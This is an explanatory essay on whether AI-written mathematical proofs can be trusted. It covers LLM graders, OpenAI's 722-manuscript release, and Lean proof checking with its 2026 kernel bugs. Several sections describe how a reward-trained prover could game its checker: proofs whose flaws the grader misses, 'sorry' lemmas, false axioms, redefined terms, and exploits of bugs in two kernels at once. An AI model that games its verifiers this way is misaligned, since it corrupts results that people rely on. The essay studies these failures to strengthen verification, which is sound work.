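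In *Reliability of Mathematical Inference* (2021), Jeremy Avigad, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and an early user of Lean, keeps the usual view that a written proof is correct only if a formal derivation exists. The puzzle is how people could meet that standard, because derivations are long and one wrong step invalidates them. For illustration, if a person had a 99.999% chance of getting each step right, the chance of completing a million-step derivation without error would be about 1 in 22,000.

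Avigad answers that mathematicians split an argument into self-contained parts, test claims on examples, reuse familiar methods, and often have more than one way to see why a result should hold. An error then tends to stay small, and someone who understands the plan can repair it. Dehn's lemma fits this description fairly well, although the repair took 47 years. The account also suggests that a loop's written proofs might be less reliable than a person's even if they looked the same on the page, because a model trained to produce text that a checker accepts may write in the style of a well-structured argument without having tested anything on examples.

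*Rigour and proof* explains what makes a proof valid by how people learn to read and write valid ones. If reliability is a learned skill, that would explain why people with the same training share gaps in it, as the audience at Artin's seminar did.

De Toffoli (2021), in *A Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, accepts that mathematicians can be justified and still be wrong. She uses the term "simil-proof" for an argument that competent people have checked and accepted as a proof, whether or not it really is one. Kempe's argument was a simil-proof, so a reader in 1885 could be justified in believing the four-colour theorem because of it. She adds that a person has this kind of justification only if they could in principle share their argument with others.

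The million-line proof doesn't fit that condition well. People can send the file to colleagues but have no argument to explain to them. A mathematician who believes the theorem because Lean accepted it seems to be like someone relying on an excellent expert. That person has good reason to believe the theorem, but probably lacks what De Toffoli means by mathematical justification, which people need when they do mathematics themselves and take responsibility for it. Good reason to believe a theorem is enough for deciding whether it belongs in a library. The condition matters more when something goes wrong, because someone then has to understand the argument well enough to tell which step to change.

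### What people want from a proof besides the truth

William Thurston, a leading geometer, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the aim of mathematics is for people to understand it. He thought few people had seriously doubted the four-colour theorem after Appel and Haken's proof. People were dissatisfied because they wanted to know why the theorem was true, and they couldn't learn that from the computer's part of the proof.

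Thurston had seen theorems accumulate without much understanding. Early in his career, he proved many results in quick succession about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and within a few years most other mathematicians had left the subject. He thought this was partly because the papers recorded his results without passing on the way of thinking behind them. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into helping others learn to think about them, and published less than he could have.

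By this standard the million-line proof has achieved very little so far, but that isn't a reason to doubt the theorem. Thurston also believed that mathematicians' reliability comes mostly from thinking hard about ideas rather than from checking formal steps. That was certainly true in 1994, since hardly anyone formalized anything then. But a description of how people worked doesn't show that a mechanical check is weak evidence.

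The same two concerns, reliability and understanding, came up together in October 2026, after OpenAI released more than 700 files of AI-written mathematics. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) said that mathematicians had not asked for the work and that OpenAI had disregarded research norms that keep mathematics "trustworthy, ethically researched, and in the public interest". It rejected the claim that the release advanced the subject and called the release "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding.

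AHM did not name any result as false. Most of its statement is about who should decide what mathematicians work on and what counts as progress. Its one claim about reliability, that the norms guarantee trustworthy mathematics, is close to the position of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, and needs more defence than such a short statement could give. "Guarantee" is too strong for norms under which a false theorem could have two published proofs. The complaint about understanding doesn't depend on the claim about reliability, and would remain even with a perfect checker.

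Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) like proof assistants and are generally optimistic about AI, but they are still worried. They say in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a formal proof isn't worth much if nobody uses it. Their main example is the formal verification of Fermat's Last Theorem by Anthropic's model Claude, which took 13 million lines written over 11 days. Kevin Buzzard praised the result and carried on with a separate project to formalize a more modern proof. Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem, so a correct proof that people can't use added little to what they knew.

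They report a similar outcome for sphere packing, the problem of how densely equal spheres can fill space. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. produced an AI-written formalization of results that a team of mathematicians was already formalizing. The team found that cleaning up the code was more trouble than it was worth, so they threw it away and started again, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues write that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all", because it wastes money, discourages good research and could damage the habits that research depends on. None of this casts doubt on whether the theorems are true.

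In their third example, by contrast, people learned something important from a formal proof before they understood it. OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, have solutions that blow up in finite time. The written proof was mostly incomprehensible, but it came with a Lean formalization, and Avigad and colleagues say there now seems to be little doubt that the solution is correct. People were also angry about how OpenAI had obtained the result and who deserved credit for the ideas, and they worried that a focus on correctness would discourage the exploration that the problem's prize was meant to encourage.

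The difference between Fermat and Navier–Stokes matters for closed loops because they work mostly on statements that nobody has proved before. A formal check may be the only good evidence that a new conjecture is true, so the check adds far more than it did for Fermat. But new conjectures lack the centuries of discussion that made everyone confident of what Fermat's statement meant. When a loop produces a million-line proof about an object it has just defined, people need to understand at least the definition and the statement before they can say what they have learned.

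## Checking written proofs with language models and human readers

When a system writes its proofs in prose, there is no kernel to reject the bad ones, so a language model or a person has to read them. Any reader will sometimes pass a wrong proof or reject a correct one. Passing a wrong proof is usually worse in a closed loop because the proof goes into the library, whereas a mistaken rejection leads to another attempt.

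### How a model grades a proof

The simplest grader is a language model that receives a problem, a proof and a rubric (a written scoring scale). *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a rubric with three levels. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap gets 0. The model has to summarize the faults it found before it gives a score. Kempe's argument for the four-colour theorem should get 0, even though the theorem is true and most of the steps are correct.

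Some graders look for the error in a proof, because a score alone doesn't help anyone repair it. The first wrong step matters most, since everything after it may depend on it. Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, used GPT-5 as both prover and verifier, with different instructions for each role. When the verifier rejects a proof, it returns the location of the error and the evidence for it, and the prover revises the proof. This continues until the verifier accepts a proof or the process reaches its limit on rounds. Locating the error also helps human readers, who can check one alleged mistake much faster than they can read the whole proof.

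A grader can also read the same proof several times and vote. The voting rule matters a great deal. Suppose each reading has a 30% chance of spotting the flaw in a wrong proof and a 10% chance of objecting to a right one, and suppose that the readings are independent:

| Rule for accepting a proof (illustrative) | Wrong proof passes | Right proof rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reading finds no fault | 70% | 10% |
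| At least 5 of 8 readings find no fault | 81% | 0.5% |
| All 8 readings find no fault | 6% | 57% |
| All 8 find no fault that survives a second look | 8% | 8% |

Majority voting makes the grader worse at catching this flaw because most readings miss it. Requiring a proof to pass all eight readings lets through only 6% of wrong proofs but rejects 57% of right ones. The last row adds a second check of each objection, assuming that this check upholds 90% of valid objections and dismisses 90% of mistaken ones. The share of right proofs rejected then falls to 8%, while the share of wrong proofs that pass rises only to 8%. The real gains are smaller because readings by one model often miss the same flaws, and more readings won't catch a flaw that the model can't detect.

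### Training the prover and the grader together

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a single model that learned both to write proofs and to grade them. Shao and colleagues started with the grader. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write candidate proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The grader then earned

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the grader's. A second factor, R_format, checks that the answer follows the required layout. Under this reward, passing a fatally flawed proof costs exactly as much as failing a perfect one, so the grader has no incentive to be stricter about the mistake that does more damage in a loop.

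The reward also had a loophole. A grader could give a bad proof the 0 it deserved, invent the reason, and still get full marks. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, a second grader that reads the first one's objections and scores whether the faults exist and justify the verdict. The grader's reward became

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. Since the meta-verifier itself measured that quality, some of the rise could reflect its own tastes.

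Next came the prover, which started as a copy of the trained grader. It writes a proof, then grades its own work on the same rubric. Its reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z), with R_Z = R_score × R_meta.

Here R_Y is the grader's score for the proof. R_Z rewards the prover for a self-assessment that matches the grader's score and describes the faults accurately. With the right layout and a perfect score from the meta-verifier, the rewards are:

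| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover always earns a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for leaving out one that the grader has found. Shao and colleagues added this part of the reward because the prover, when asked to write and assess a proof in one go, tended to rate the proof correct even if the separate grader easily found mistakes.

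But the first column contains the grader's score, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the proof is actually correct. Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw that the grader and the meta-verifier both miss. If the prover declares the proof perfect, it earns 1.00, compared with 0.24 for a proof whose flaw all three identify. Training therefore pushes the prover towards proofs in which the grader finds no flaws. Many of those will be correct, but the rest will have flaws that the grader misses.

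The remedy was to keep improving the grader as the prover improved. At first, mathematicians scored the harder new proofs with help from the grader's analyses. Later, a program scored them by running many analyses of each proof and having the meta-verifier vote on every reported fault. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score are upheld, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a legitimate fault, the proof gets 1. The program discards unclear cases or sends them to people. This procedure entirely replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement when they checked.

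This is efficient, and it probably works well for faults that the grader detects occasionally, since more readings will turn them up. But if the grader never detects a proof's fault, the proof gets the label 1 and trains the next grader to accept that kind of argument. Only the checks against expert judgement could reveal this self-confirming error.

For the hardest problems, the finished system started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 analyses. Even if each analysis independently objected to a correct proof only 1% of the time, that proof would have just a 53% chance of passing all 64.

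### How often people agree with the grader

Mathematicians assessed the system's best proofs from three competitions. It fully solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses, and on the other problems the model typically identified the real faults in its own work. The model's assessments therefore agreed well with the mathematicians', but on only 24 problems. Competition problems also usually have known solutions of reasonable length, whereas a conjecture that an AI system poses may be false and so have no proof.

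Another of Shao and colleagues' comparisons deserves less weight. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 school-competition problems, but its own grader scored all the proofs, and only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to score well with that grader.

Google DeepMind's study of the Erdős problems, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), shows what can happen on open questions. An AI agent attempted 700 problems that an online database listed as open, and a model that checked the written answers narrowed them to 212 candidates. Mathematicians gave a clear verdict on 200:

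| Verdict on the candidate answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but answers a different question from the one Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct, and answers the intended question | 13 |

So more than two-thirds of the answers that passed the model's check were wrong. Few of the 700 attempts can have been right, so even a fairly strict checker could have accepted mostly wrong answers, as in the earlier example with 30 right proofs in 1,000. The checker may therefore have passed less than two-thirds of all the wrong answers.

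The 50 answers in the middle row were technically correct but didn't address the intended question, often because the problem's literal wording allowed a trivial answer that Erdős clearly didn't have in mind. Even a perfect grader would pass such an answer if it only compared the proof with the wording. Only 13 of the 63 technically correct answers addressed the intended question, and several of those came from solutions already in the literature.

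An and colleagues' QED system did far better, as experts were satisfied with all 17 proofs it accepted. But it differed in more than its grading, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better grader. Both results also cover only accepted proofs. To learn how often a grader rejects correct proofs, people would have to read a sample of its rejections, which is tedious and unlikely to turn up a theorem.

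Some systems use Lean to help judge written answers. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, had a model sample many answers to each problem and translate them into Lean, then chose the most common answer that Lean could prove. The chosen answer was right 96% of the time when most of the sampled answers had Lean proofs, but only 20% of the time when few did, partly because many of the translations didn't match the question. Failing to prove an answer in Lean isn't a reason to reject it, since the translation may be faulty or the library may lack a necessary fact.

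People can also change their minds about whether a research-level proof is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented a model's attempts at ten problems set by specialists, with the warning that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. One attempt seemed likely to be correct at first, but no longer did after experts and the wider community criticized it.

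### OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. According to the count in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

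The model worked on existing problems instead of inventing its own, so this was not a closed loop. But it produced proofs much faster than people could read them, as a closed loop would.

About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), although some of that code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. OpenAI warned in the files accompanying the release that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

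Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) cites OpenAI's change log entry for 7 October, which describes a sign error that invalidated the argument in one manuscript. Two others used its construction, so OpenAI withdrew all three. None of them had Lean code. By 10 October, 14 other papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

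A complete formal proof would almost certainly have exposed the sign error, because Lean won't accept a calculation with the wrong sign. A careful reader of only the two later papers might have missed it, since the mistake was in the construction those papers borrowed.

### Why three withdrawals don't give an error rate

Dividing 3 by 722 gives 0.4%, but this isn't the error rate, because nobody knows how many of the papers anyone had read closely by 7 October. If readers had thoroughly checked 20 papers and found one with an original error, the rate among those would be 5%, whereas if they had checked 200, it would be 0.5%. Constantin reports that one mathematician, who had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, doubted that all the results had been properly checked.

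The numerator is just as unclear. The three withdrawals came from one mistake, so they count as three failed papers but only one error. Including the 14 repaired papers raises the total to 17, or 2.4% of the release, but a repair could be anything from adding a missing hypothesis to rewriting the argument. The papers with Lean proofs should also be counted separately, since a kernel had already checked at least part of their content. Roughly 400 papers had no Lean code, and 3 of 400 is about 0.8%.

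These figures are best treated as lower limits. On the first day, readers tend to find the errors that are easiest to see, and the historical cases suggest that others can take decades to find. As with journals, a useful estimate would need a random sample, and even that would cover only the papers OpenAI chose to release.

### When the reader makes the mistake

A count of reported errors can also be too high, because objections can be wrong. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten earlier results, all with Lean proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of these results. One assessment reported a reversed condition in a proof about quantum parallel repetition, which concerns players who try to win many copies of a game at once.

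The proof selects copies of the game step by step. Its condition is that, if the players have won all the copies selected so far, their average chance of *losing* one of the rest is above some threshold δ. The manuscript writes winning as W and losing as W with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewer read a condition about the average chance of *winning*.

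The two conditions are very different. If the players win each remaining copy 90% of the time and δ is 0.2, the real condition fails because their 10% loss rate is below the threshold, while the altered one holds easily. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which might have a counterexample, but that formula wasn't in the manuscript. The reviewers withdrew the claim after looking at the typeset page, and no confirmed error remains in the part of the argument they examined.

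An AI grader that reads extracted text could make the same mistake, and so could a panel of graders from different companies if they all received the same file. The panel would then agree, with a convincing explanation, that a correct proof was wrong. A lost symbol could also turn a false formula into a true one. Keeping the original source and checking objections against it would catch both kinds of error.

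Sienicki and Sienicki also separate four outcomes that a single score tends to merge: a confirmed error, a gap that nobody has filled, a missing explanation that a reader can supply, and a check that didn't go deep enough to support a verdict. The last applied to the proof of a sharp inequality for volumes. Neither of its two assessments confirmed an error, but the recommendation was minor revisions in one and major revisions in the other, because some analytic steps were too compressed to verify. DeepSeekMath-V2's rubric has no score for an inconclusive check, and its automatic labelling gives a proof a score of 1 if repeated analyses find no legitimate fault. A result should stay out of a library until someone finishes checking it.

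Later work provided some independent evidence for OpenAI's ten results. Another researcher proved a stronger theorem about how hard it is to approximate the closest point in a lattice. If its definitions and assumptions match those of OpenAI's theorem, it implies OpenAI's result whether or not OpenAI's proof is right. OpenAI's model had also refuted Connes's rigidity conjecture, and a separate counterexample means that the refutation no longer depends on one argument. The counterexample came from outside OpenAI's project, but its author disclosed help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

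### How reading time limits human checking

Most of OpenAI's October papers had no such follow-up when they appeared, so someone had to read them. Suppose a specialist needs two full working weeks (80 hours) to check one properly. The roughly 400 papers without Lean code would then take about 32,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work for one person. By comparison, at three hours per result, ChatGPT Pro's thinking time for all 372 results comes to about 1,100 hours. A second independent reader for each paper would double the reading time.

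More readers would help, but only if they know the subject and can follow the text. In late October, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, wrote that the papers could be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. They set up a public project to improve the papers and invited everyone from students to professors, with reviewers assigned by subject. Rewriting a proof is slow, but it makes people work through the argument, and the next reader can check the clearer version faster.

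A proof's page count can understate the work of checking it. One of the October papers is a 62-page proof about whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that it depends on two other new results from the same release, both unconfirmed at the time, so a reader has to check all three papers to know whether the theorem is true. By contrast, a 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function has a formal version whose main statement takes nine lines and uses mathlib's own definition of the function. Because Lean checks the formal proof, a reader can concentrate on those nine lines instead of the 199 pages.

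Le Duc and Liberti had run into the same bottleneck a year earlier, with far fewer proofs. Their system produced arguments for five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems and almost a third of 66 open conjectures about cyclic numbers. It also proposed new conjectures in three fields and wrote proofs of some of them. They planned for people to confirm only that each Lean statement matched the written one, and for Lean to check the rest. But the formalization, done partly by people, took much longer than expected. Although GPT-5 had accepted the proofs, Le Duc and Liberti warned at the top of their paper that readers should not yet take any of them as correct.

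## How a proof assistant checks a proof, and how the checker can fail

Relying on Lean to check a proof, as readers of OpenAI's formalized papers could, is only as safe as Lean's kernel and the software around it. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that for many years people found very few serious bugs in the kernel. In the summer of 2026, they found several within weeks, mostly with help from AI models.

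### From text to kernel

Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the manual page for a proof-checking tool, uses a very short Lean theorem as its example. With different names, it reads:

theorem sum_swap (x y : Nat) : x + y = y + x := Nat.add_comm x y

The part before ":=" states that x + y = y + x for any natural numbers x and y. The part after it is the proof, which just cites the library theorem Nat.add_comm.

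The front end, meaning the parts of Lean that turn this text into something the kernel can check, fills in what the text leaves out, such as the fact that "+" here means addition of natural numbers. It then builds the proof term, a complete expression in the kernel's small language. Longer proofs usually rely on tactics, which are commands that run a program to construct the term. Tactics can be very complicated and may have bugs, but as The Lean Language Reference explains, the kernel checks whatever term they produce, so their bugs don't make Lean unsound (able to accept theorems that don't follow from the axioms). An AI prover can likewise be unreliable without making Lean unsound, provided that the kernel checks its output.

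In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a value of that type, much as 5 is a value of the type Nat. To check a proof, the kernel therefore checks that a value has the right type. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide by Chris Bailey, who wrote an alternative kernel called nanoda, sets out the procedure. For the theorem above, it comes to three steps:

1. The kernel confirms that no earlier theorem has the same name, that the statement is a proper type, and that every variable in it has been introduced.
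2. It works out the type of the proof term. Nat.add_comm establishes n + m = m + n for all n and m, so applying it to x and y gives x + y = y + x.
3. It tests whether this type matches the stated one. The match allows for computation, so 2 + 2 and 4 count as the same.

If a faulty tactic had produced Nat.add_comm y x instead, the kernel would have worked out the type y + x = x + y and rejected the proof. That equation is also true, but it isn't the one in the theorem.

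### Axioms and "sorry"

The kernel accepts an axiom without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof pick an element from any type that has one, and the third lets a proof treat related objects as equal, as people do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. But anyone can declare a new axiom, including a false one, and the kernel will accept theorems that depend on it.

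Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for an unwritten proof. The front end replaces it with an axiom, sorryAx, which supplies a "proof" of any statement. The placeholder is useful for planning. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a large model outlined a proof with "sorry" at each gap, and a smaller model then tried to fill the gaps one by one.

Lean normally warns about a theorem with "sorry" in its own proof, but not about another theorem that cites it. The editor puts a blue double check mark beside a theorem that Lean has accepted, and The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that this mark appears even if the theorem relies on an unfinished result. Suppose a loop stores "n² + n + 41 is always prime" with "sorry" as its proof. A later theorem that cites it will look finished, and only a list of the axioms behind that theorem will reveal the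 gap.

The list can also show that a proof depends on compiled code. Lean versions up to 4.28.0 recorded an extra axiom when a proof ran a calculation as a compiled program instead of having the kernel work through it. This is faster, but the proof then relies on the whole compiler being correct, as well as the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) notes that compiler bugs have led to proofs of False, the statement that should have no proof.

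### Stored proofs and the older design

Because Lean stores proof terms, a second program can check them later. Isabelle, HOL Light and HOL4 follow an older design by Robin Milner, which doesn't need stored proofs. Milner made "theorem" a protected data type, so that only the kernel can create theorems. The kernel provides one function for each rule of inference. For example, one function takes the theorem "A" and the theorem "if A then B" and returns the theorem "B". The rest of the software can call these functions in any order but has no other way to make a theorem. The kernel checks each step as it happens, so the system can then discard it.

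Milner's design saves a great deal of memory, but stored terms let someone who receives a proof export it to a plain data file and check it on another machine without running any of the prover's code. In Milner's design, people usually recheck a proof by rerunning its script in the same system. Stored terms seem worth the memory for a closed loop, because people who rely on the library may have good reason not to trust the system that built it.

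### Four steps for checking a machine-written proof

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This may sound unfair to the model, but it is the right policy for a closed loop, because the loop stores or rewards whatever the checker accepts. Checking such a proof takes four steps:

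1. Compile the proof in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where code can't affect the rest of the machine. Lean files can run arbitrary programs while they compile.
2. List the axioms behind the theorem. Lean's command for this also covers every earlier result that the proof uses, and it should report nothing beyond the three standard axioms.
3. Compare the proved theorem with a fixed statement in a separate file that the prover can't change.
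4. Export the proof term and recheck it with other kernels.

Compiling a large proof can take a lot of memory. Xena describes how Kevin Buzzard put Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem into a sandbox on his own machine and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also recommends checking that the build includes the file with the main theorem, since a project can compile without it.

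Compiling without errors isn't enough either. As Rute (2025) pointed out on the Lean community's chat server, if Lean simply drops a theorem, the kernel has nothing to object to. The other three steps deal with this and several other failures. Suppose a prover attempts the false conjecture that n² + n + 41 is always prime and produces a file that compiles anyway:

| What the file does | Step that exposes it |
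|---|---|
| Leaves the theorem out | Comparing with the fixed statement |
| Cites a lemma with "sorry" as its proof | Listing the axioms |
| Declares the claim as a new axiom | Listing the axioms |
| Redefines "prime" as "odd and greater than 1" | Comparing with the fixed statement |
| Triggers a bug in the official kernel | Rechecking with a kernel that doesn't have the bug |

Comparator, the tool that Hu and colleagues used for their graph conjectures, automates most of this. It builds the proof in a sandbox and exports the term. Outside the sandbox, it checks the axioms, compares the theorem with the fixed statement and runs the term through the kernel again. A good comparison covers definitions as well as the theorem. Axiom Math's tool, for instance, rejects a file that gives a definition a different value from the one in the fixed statement.

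In a closed loop, the conjecturer writes the fixed statement, so none of the four steps would catch a mistake in it.

### The kernel faults of summer 2026

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a proof could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Comparator was not affected because it runs the two in separate processes.

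A more serious case followed three days later. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main alternative kernel, accepted it.

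In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on one complicated kind of definition. Nanoda made that check but skipped a different one, and the "disproof" relied on both omissions. Someone else had already reported nanoda's bug, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

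According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar knew that the proof was invalid and published it to publicize his company, which uses a different proof checker. He wasn't claiming to have settled the conjecture, and anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the trick. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour. They warned in *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) that the bug could get past Comparator too, and advised people to update nanoda as well as Lean.

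Lean4lean, another alternative kernel, had the same bug as the official one, so using it as a second checker would not have helped. Mario Carneiro wrote it in Lean itself, as *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes, and copied the bug when he adapted the official kernel's treatment of these definitions. Knight and Leveson's programmers, by contrast, had made the same mistakes as one another without any contact.

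Two separately written kernels protect well against accidents, because a bad proof is unlikely to hit a bug in each by chance. But someone who knows a bug in each kernel can write one proof that exploits both, even if the bugs are unrelated. A prover rewarded only for proofs that pass both kernels has an incentive to find such a proof.

Some people suggested restricting the features that let users extend Lean, since the front end would have caught the bad definition if the proof had gone through it. De Moura rejected this because the front end is untrusted by design, so the kernel has to reject bad input on its own.

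Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel for more bugs with an AI model specialized for cybersecurity. De Moura links to six resulting fixes. Going by The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), three fixed soundness bugs, one fixed a possible soundness bug, and two fixed bugs with no known effect on soundness. Only one of the six bugs could have let a bad proof past Comparator when it used just the official kernel.

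A proof assistant can also show a bad proof as checked even when the kernel's logic is fine. In September, while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method, the security company Trail of Bits found a bug in a low-level Lean function that cuts pieces out of text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) has a screenshot of Lean 4.33.1 showing blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version through 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the first test release of 4.34.0.

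### Does a second checker ever catch anything?

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks storing proofs wastes memory. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written five days after Kumar's stunt, he compared it to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. He said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. When a kernel finally did miss one, the independent checker missed it too.

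De Moura published his account two days later. He reported that nanoda had caught every bug found in the later search, including the one that could have got past Comparator. This is good evidence that a second kernel can catch what the first one misses. It isn't quite the example Paulson had asked for, because people found these bugs by looking for them, not because nanoda had rejected a theorem that somebody believed. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected even Kumar's proof.

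The lack of earlier examples is also weak evidence against using a second checker. *Lean4Lean* records that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean, during its release history. Even a perfect second checker would have caught almost no errors if there were almost none to catch. AI models have since become good at finding such bugs, so the past record is a poor guide to how often a second checker will be needed.

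Paulson's other argument, about the size of the kernel, is stronger. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining new kinds of data, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. Isabelle derives similar definitions from a few basic axioms, which is tedious for the developers but keeps the work outside the kernel. A mistake in a derivation may make a proof fail, but it can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. Paulson doesn't claim this prevents every bug. Isabelle has had a few soundness bugs, and he recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares about soundness above all.

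Lean's developers seem to accept part of this criticism. They are revising Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write, and Breitner has built a tool that translates complicated data definitions into a handful of basic ones. A closed loop would benefit from both a smaller kernel, which has fewer places for bugs, and a second kernel, which may catch the bugs that remain.

### Kernels with a proof of their own

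Testing can reveal a bug in a kernel but can't show that there are none. Breitner therefore wanted a checker that came with a mathematical guarantee. On 30 July, he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would use a small, separate system for set theory to justify each step it took. Each proof it accepted would then come with its own justification, so nobody would have to prove anything about the checker as a whole. After a few weeks, the program could handle a sizeable part of mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and Breitner dropped the idea.

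Breitner then built con-leche, a kernel written in Lean. Claude wrote both the program and the proof that it is consistent, under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura explains the result in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they can all be interpreted as statements about ordinary sets in a way that makes every theorem true. The proposition False isn't true under any interpretation, so con-leche's algorithm can never accept a proof of it. The guarantee doesn't slow con-leche down. On mathlib, it executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds.

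Several things still have to be right:

- The set theory behind the proof must be consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system with basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.
- The official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof, so it must have been right about that one proof.
- The compiler must translate con-leche correctly into machine code, and the software it runs on, such as the routines for very large numbers, must work.
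- The hardware must work.

The dependence on the official kernel is a small worry, even though it looks circular. The bugs that de Moura describes could be reached only by bypassing Lean's normal front end, and an ordinary mistake in the consistency proof would be unlikely to trigger one. Anyone who still doubts the result can recheck the proof with nanoda. Claude's authorship of con-leche also matters less than it might seem, even in a loop where Claude is the prover, because nobody has to trust Claude that the proof is correct. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement of consistency means what it should.

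Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into the programming language Rust, deals with the risk from the compiler. Breitner used AI to write the translation, then proved with a tool called Aeneas that it follows con-leche's algorithm. The two programs rely on different compilers and supporting software, so a bug in one of these is unlikely to affect both programs in the same way.

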